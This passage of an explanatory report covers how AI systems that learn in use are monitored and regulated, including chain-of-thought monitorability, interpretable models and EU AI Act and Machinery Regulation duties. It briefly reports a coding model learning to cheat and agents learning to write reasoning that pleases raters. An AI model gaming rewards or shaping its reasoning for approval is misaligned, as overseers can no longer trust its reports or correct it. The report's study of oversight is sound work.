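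*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes a decline in monitorability to badly chosen rewards, while *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) finds that training for shorter reasoning need not cause one. Training may also improve monitorability or faithfulness. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats monitorability as a training goal, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes promising results from training that makes the information behind an answer pass through the written reasoning.

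When a system learns from its users, its reasoning should not affect its reward. If customers can read an agent's reasoning before they rate its answer, their ratings train both, and the agent may learn to write whatever reasoning reads well.

A new design could remove the written steps altogether. Some researchers are developing models that do part of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a September 2026 Fortune article about safety experts who were alarmed by reports that OpenAI's Astra model used a new architecture, because they feared it would make models harder to control.

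### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that high-stakes decisions should not depend on after-the-fact explanations. She favors models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score. She reasons that an explanation of a complicated model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the model and nobody would need the original. So it must be wrong for some cases, and the person affected can't tell which.

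She also argues, contrary to common belief, that readable models often perform about as well as complicated ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. Her best-known example is a rule list for predicting rearrest that uses only age, sex and the number of previous offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used.

One objection is that readable models don't perform well enough for every task. Muschalik and colleagues note that single decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, are readable if small but lack stability and predictive power, so practitioners usually combine many of them into an unreadable "forest". Nobody has a short list of rules that can write software or interpret a scan from its raw pixels. Being able to read a model also doesn't necessarily make people better at overseeing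 it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), found that people who could see a simple model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because of the extra information.

Rudin's argument is still strong for the sepsis alarm and the lender, whose inputs are mostly meaningful numbers. A hospital should at least build a points score and measure how many more cases the complicated model detects than the score does. If the difference is one case a month, clear reasons for every alert may be worth more than detecting that extra case.

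Learning complicates the choice because a readable model can become hard to read. A decision tree that adds one question a week has 52 more after a year. The hospital can prevent this by including a size limit in the update check, so that a tree at the limit has to drop a question before it adds another. A points score stays the same length, and staff can describe an update to it in one line, such as "fever now counts for 2 points instead of 1". But 52 of these lines a year would be hard to remember, so the hospital might also limit how many numbers can change in a month. Both limits slow the learning somewhat.

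Advice based on a readable model can still go out of date when the model changes, as it did for the lender's applicant, even though the lender's rule fits on one line. But a readable rule makes it obvious why the applicant was refused the second time.

A tree can also change its whole structure without changing any decision. Muschalik and colleagues call this a syntactic change, as opposed to a semantic change, which alters what the model does. Nurses who had learned the old tree would have to learn a new one, even though patients would notice no difference. When two candidate updates perform equally well, the hospital should therefore install the one that looks more like the version its staff already know.

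## What does the law require of systems that learn in use?

EU law has no single set of rules for systems that learn in use. What applies depends on the product or the decision involved, so the lender's model, the sepsis alarm and the warehouse robot fall under different rules:

| System | Main law | Main duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's model | The AI Act, which lists credit scoring as a high-risk use | 2 December 2027 |
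| Sepsis alarm | The AI Act and the EU's medical device rules, because an outside body would probably have to assess the alarm | 2 August 2028 |
| Warehouse robot | The Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with extra requirements for some AI by 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places most of its duties on the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and some on the deployer, which uses it. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act and in August 2027 for products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

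Almost none of these duties apply to systems that are not high-risk. Cursor's coding model learned from live users and found ways to cheat, but writing software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### The AI Act on continued learning

The Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", the definition also covers locked models. A recital (an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose) describes adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use, which seems broad enough to include an agent that only stores memories. But two of the Act's rules apply specifically to systems that "continue to learn". The Act does not define that phrase, so a supplier could argue that adding notes to a memory is not learning. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up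 text of the Act, shows that the amendment left both rules unchanged.

Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to take measures against any that remain. This fits a lender whose model wrongly refuses a group of applicants, so that the lender never gets data on whether they would have repaid. It fits the sepsis alarm less well, because the alerts that distort its training data are often correct, and a provider could argue that the output was never biased. The provider would still have to keep the alarm accurate throughout its life, which Article 15 requires of every high-risk system.

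A lender needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether a feedback loop disadvantages an ethnic group, but data protection law normally restricts the use of such data. The amendment lets both providers and deployers use it in exceptional cases if no other data would work. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias. This is a problem for a model that keeps learning, because a later update may bring the bias back after the lender has deleted the data that would reveal it.

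### Planned and unplanned changes

A provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Under Article 43(4), learned changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The FDA's change plans take a similar approach.

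The Act does not say how specific the description must be. The alarm's supplier might write that the weights may change every week as long as the alarm misses at most 5 cases per 1,000 patients. An assessor could approve that, but the hospital could need months of admissions to show that a single version met the limit. The supplier could instead cap how many decisions may differ from the approved version's. The hospital could check this much more quickly, but it would be weaker evidence of safety.

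A deployer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties. The hospital could take on these duties if it extended the alarm's learning to a children's ward that the supplier's plan did not mention. The amended Act would then require the original supplier to cooperate, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing. It is less clear who is responsible if the hospital changes nothing but the alarm's own learning changes it in ways the plan does not cover.

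Systems already in use when the rules start to apply must comply only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recital equates a significant change with a substantial modification, which depends on what the provider planned in the first assessment. An older system has had no assessment under the Act, so there is no plan to compare its learning with. A lender that installs a model in November 2027 could argue that the model's design is its learning procedure, which stays the same however much the weights change.

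The Act tells the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. The amendment set no deadline for these guidelines, though it set one of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product laws.

### Logs, overseers and monitoring

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lives, including events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't expressly require anyone to save each version of the weights, so staff might have a log showing that the alarm didn't sound one night in January but be unable to replay the decision. If the family complained after eight months, the log might be gone too, unless another law, such as one on medical records, required the hospital to keep it.

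Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The deployer must assign trained and competent people to oversight, as Gorenflos López (2025) notes in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a summary for the German machinery industry association VDMA.

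This article comes close to the conditions for effective oversight that researchers have proposed, but it does little about updates. The provider's instructions must describe planned changes, but the Act does not expressly require a notice when one happens. A nurse could receive a correct description of the learning plan and never hear that Sunday's update made the alarm worse for surgical patients. The amendment also weakened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

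Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The original Act required the Commission to impose a binding template for these plans, but the amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers can therefore adapt monitoring to their products, but because the Act sets no metrics or limits, two suppliers of similar alarms could accept very different miss rates.

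After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. A system that updates itself every week can destroy evidence of the cause even if nobody investigates, so the rule makes sense only if the provider also suspends learning or saves the version involved.

The amendment did not postpone the Act's monitoring requirements or the right to an explanation in Article 86, and both formally began to apply in August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the rules that define those systems, so neither is likely to have much effect before December 2027.

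### The missing standards

The Act's requirements are general, and technical standards are supposed to turn them into tests a company can run. If a company follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers.

In September 2025 Gorenflos López reported that most of the Act's standards were due between July and December 2026 and estimated that they would take at least 12 months longer. That would leave lenders at most a few months to apply them before their duties start.

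Standards for machines are also incomplete. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), experts were reviewing about 670 existing standards against the new Machinery Regulation. Participants worried that these standards only partly covered the regulation's requirements, especially on AI and cybersecurity. Until machinery standards for high-risk AI exist, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards, which are also late.

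### What a learning machine may and may not do

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, deals with learning more concretely than the AI Act. Its Annex III lists the safety requirements that machines must meet:

| Requirement | What it could mean for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| The machine must make no changes to its own settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while learning | It may learn new routes but may not learn to keep a shorter distance from people |
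| It must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | No learned route may take it into the staff canteen |
| People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe | Staff can delete a bad route without waiting for the next release |
| It must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions, kept for one year | The record shows what the robot detected before it braked |
| It must allow a log of interventions and uploaded safety software, kept for five years | The log shows which braking software the manufacturer installed, and when |
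| Where relevant, it must tell operators what it is going to do and why | A screen shows that it will turn left because aisle 4 is blocked |

The first requirement is strict because it covers any learned change that *could* lead to a hazard. Read literally, it rules out relying on an update check that occasionally lets a harmful change through. A shield fits the requirement better because it limits the robot's speed whatever route the robot has learned. If current technology makes a requirement impossible to meet, the regulation requires the manufacturer only to come as close as it can. A manufacturer that could have fitted a shield would find it hard to rely on this exception.

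Before selling the machine, the manufacturer also has to assess the hazards it can foresee from how it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve. For a robot that learns to carry taller stacks of boxes, these would include the stack toppling when the robot brakes.

The record-keeping rules have two gaps. First, the one-year and five-year records exist only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies, so an injured worker can't use these provisions to obtain them. Second, the five-year log covers only versions that somebody uploaded, so it omits changes a robot makes by adjusting its own weights. Another provision requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, which may include learned changes, though the text doesn't mention them. If an investigator arrived 14 months after a collision, the decision data might already be gone, and the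 log might list only the last version the manufacturer installed.

The Machinery Regulation defines a substantial modification more narrowly. The change must be unplanned, create a hazard or increase a risk, and require either new guards or protective devices that affect the safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength. Dangerous behaviour that staff could correct by deleting a learned route would probably not qualify.

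Until the July 2026 amendment, some machines were going to have to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The amendment ended most of that overlap, and only a few provisions of the AI Act still apply directly to machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as a larger change than the amendment's change to aviation law. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation becomes the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

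The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III, based on the AI Act's rules on matters such as logs, oversight, feedback loops and monitoring. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Machines sold in the 18 months before then must obey the ban on hazardous learned changes, but may face no specific rule on feedback loops.

### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

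Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessment. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components and built-in safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The regulation does not define "self-evolving".

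Suppose a camera stops an industrial press whenever it detects a hand. The manufacturer trained the camera's neural network and then froze it, so the camera learns nothing in the factory. Does the camera have self-evolving behaviour?

Intertek (2025) argues that the regulation covers behaviour that came from training, even if the model has stopped changing, because such behaviour is still complex and hard to predict. On this reading, nearly every safety function based on machine learning would need an outside assessment. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would benefit from this reading, though that doesn't make the reading wrong.

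The narrower reading covers only systems that keep learning. The ordinary meaning of "evolving" supports it, since the word normally describes something that is still changing. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* also treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. If every trained model were self-evolving, the legislators could have left out the word "self-evolving".

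Recital 55 of the regulation, which Gorenflos López quotes, supports neither side completely. It exempts software that both lacks the ability to learn or evolve and was programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. The frozen camera can no longer learn, but nobody programmed it, in the ordinary sense, to recognise hands, so it clearly meets only the first condition. Gorenflos López points out that many gradations are possible between the two extremes.

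The answer also affects which AI requirements apply. AI in a product counts as high-risk under the AI Act only if the product needs an outside assessment for health and safety reasons. On the narrow reading, the camera might therefore be subject to neither the assessment nor the requirements due in 2028.

The narrow reading seems to fit the wording better, but Intertek's concern about safety is reasonable. A frozen network may fail to recognise a hand in an unfamiliar glove, and the wearer would then be in the same danger as if the network were still learning. For now, the manufacturer has to choose between paying for an assessment it may not need and risking an unlawful sale.

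Official guidance is arriving slowly. In France, a working group that included the labour ministry, Michelin and Schneider Electric wrote UNM's *Guide pratique sur la notion d'IA* (2025), which explains these systems but warns that its contents may need revision. The Commission's guide has taken longer. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) describes a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions and slow progress on substantial modification.

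According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group endorsed four chapters of the guide on 5 November 2026. One explains the five-year log, but none explains the ban on hazardous learned changes. In October the drafters had still not fully approved the text on AI safety functions. The guide will not be binding, so a court could reject its reading of "self-evolving".

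### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a listed high-risk system contributes to a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An applicant the lender refuses could use this right, but the family of a patient the sepsis alarm missed probably could not. The right covers the Act's listed uses, not AI that is high-risk only as part of a product.

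EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of the extent to which different data would have changed the result could be sufficient. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

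The Court did not discuss models that keep changing. But a lender that has saved only its current model can't reliably explain the procedure it applied in January, so the ruling gives lenders with self-learning models a strong reason to keep old versions. The ruling does not help the applicant who earned a promotion on the lender's advice and was refused again under a new rule. It concerns how a company reached a past decision, and doesn't require the company to honour its advice or say when that advice expires.

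The right is harder to use when a person makes the final decision. A nurse decides what to do about a sepsis alert, so the decision is not fully automated. If the system raises no alert, a patient's family might argue that nobody reviewed that result, but a court might not regard a missing alert as a decision.

### Aircraft, cars and Japan

Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The EU Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, and excludes learning in operation. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, but the amendment does not directly change this exclusion.

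UN Regulation No. 156 allows cars to receive new software after sale. The manufacturer must track software versions and assess whether an update affects functions that authorities have approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authorities. These rules suit a company that collects data from its fleet, retrains a model centrally and releases a new version. But a car that altered its own driving software on the road would make changes that nobody had assessed.

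Japan's approach to medical devices is closer to the AI Act's rule on planned changes. Under a rule in place since 2020, a manufacturer can agree a plan for future changes with the regulator, then notify the regulator and make the changes without a full new approval. As in the EU and the US, the manufacturer has to know in advance roughly what the device will learn.

### What could an inspector check?

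Some of these rules are easy to check. An inspector can press the stop button, ask for last year's logs, or send the warehouse robot towards the edge of its permitted area and see whether it turns back. They can also check whether a provider's plan contains numerical limits.

Checking whether a system stayed within its plan is much harder. Suppose 5 of the sepsis alarm's 52 versions in a year broke a limit. An inspector who tested only the version in use on one random day would have about a 10% chance of testing one of those five. If the hospital had saved every version, the inspector could test ten at random and have a 67% chance of including at least one of the five. The law requires logs but does not expressly require saved versions, which makes the second method difficult.

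Other duties depend on judgement. Developers must reduce feedback loops "as far as possible", but there is no agreed test for when they have done enough. The robot's stated reason for turning left may be easy to understand but not be what caused the turn. An inspector can check that there is a stop button and a trained nurse, but learns little from this about whether the nurse would notice a mistake.

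The outside assessment also comes before most of the learning. According to a statement quoted in Enjeux (2025), AI that continues to learn has to be reassessed during operation. Assessors will need expertise in this, and the amended AI Act's list of what each assessor is competent to examine has a separate category for "AI systems that learn from their environment". But public authorities have to enforce the rules after sale, and the minutes of the European Commission's April meeting describe these authorities as under-resourced.

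The EU's AI Office has stronger powers when one company builds both a general-purpose model and the system based on it. The Office can usually order the company to give it access and to retain any data it needs for an investigation. Such an order could stop the company from deleting old versions. This power doesn't cover AI in medical devices and machinery, so for the sepsis alarm and the warehouse robot, national authorities would have to ask for old versions and could get them only if the supplier had kept them.
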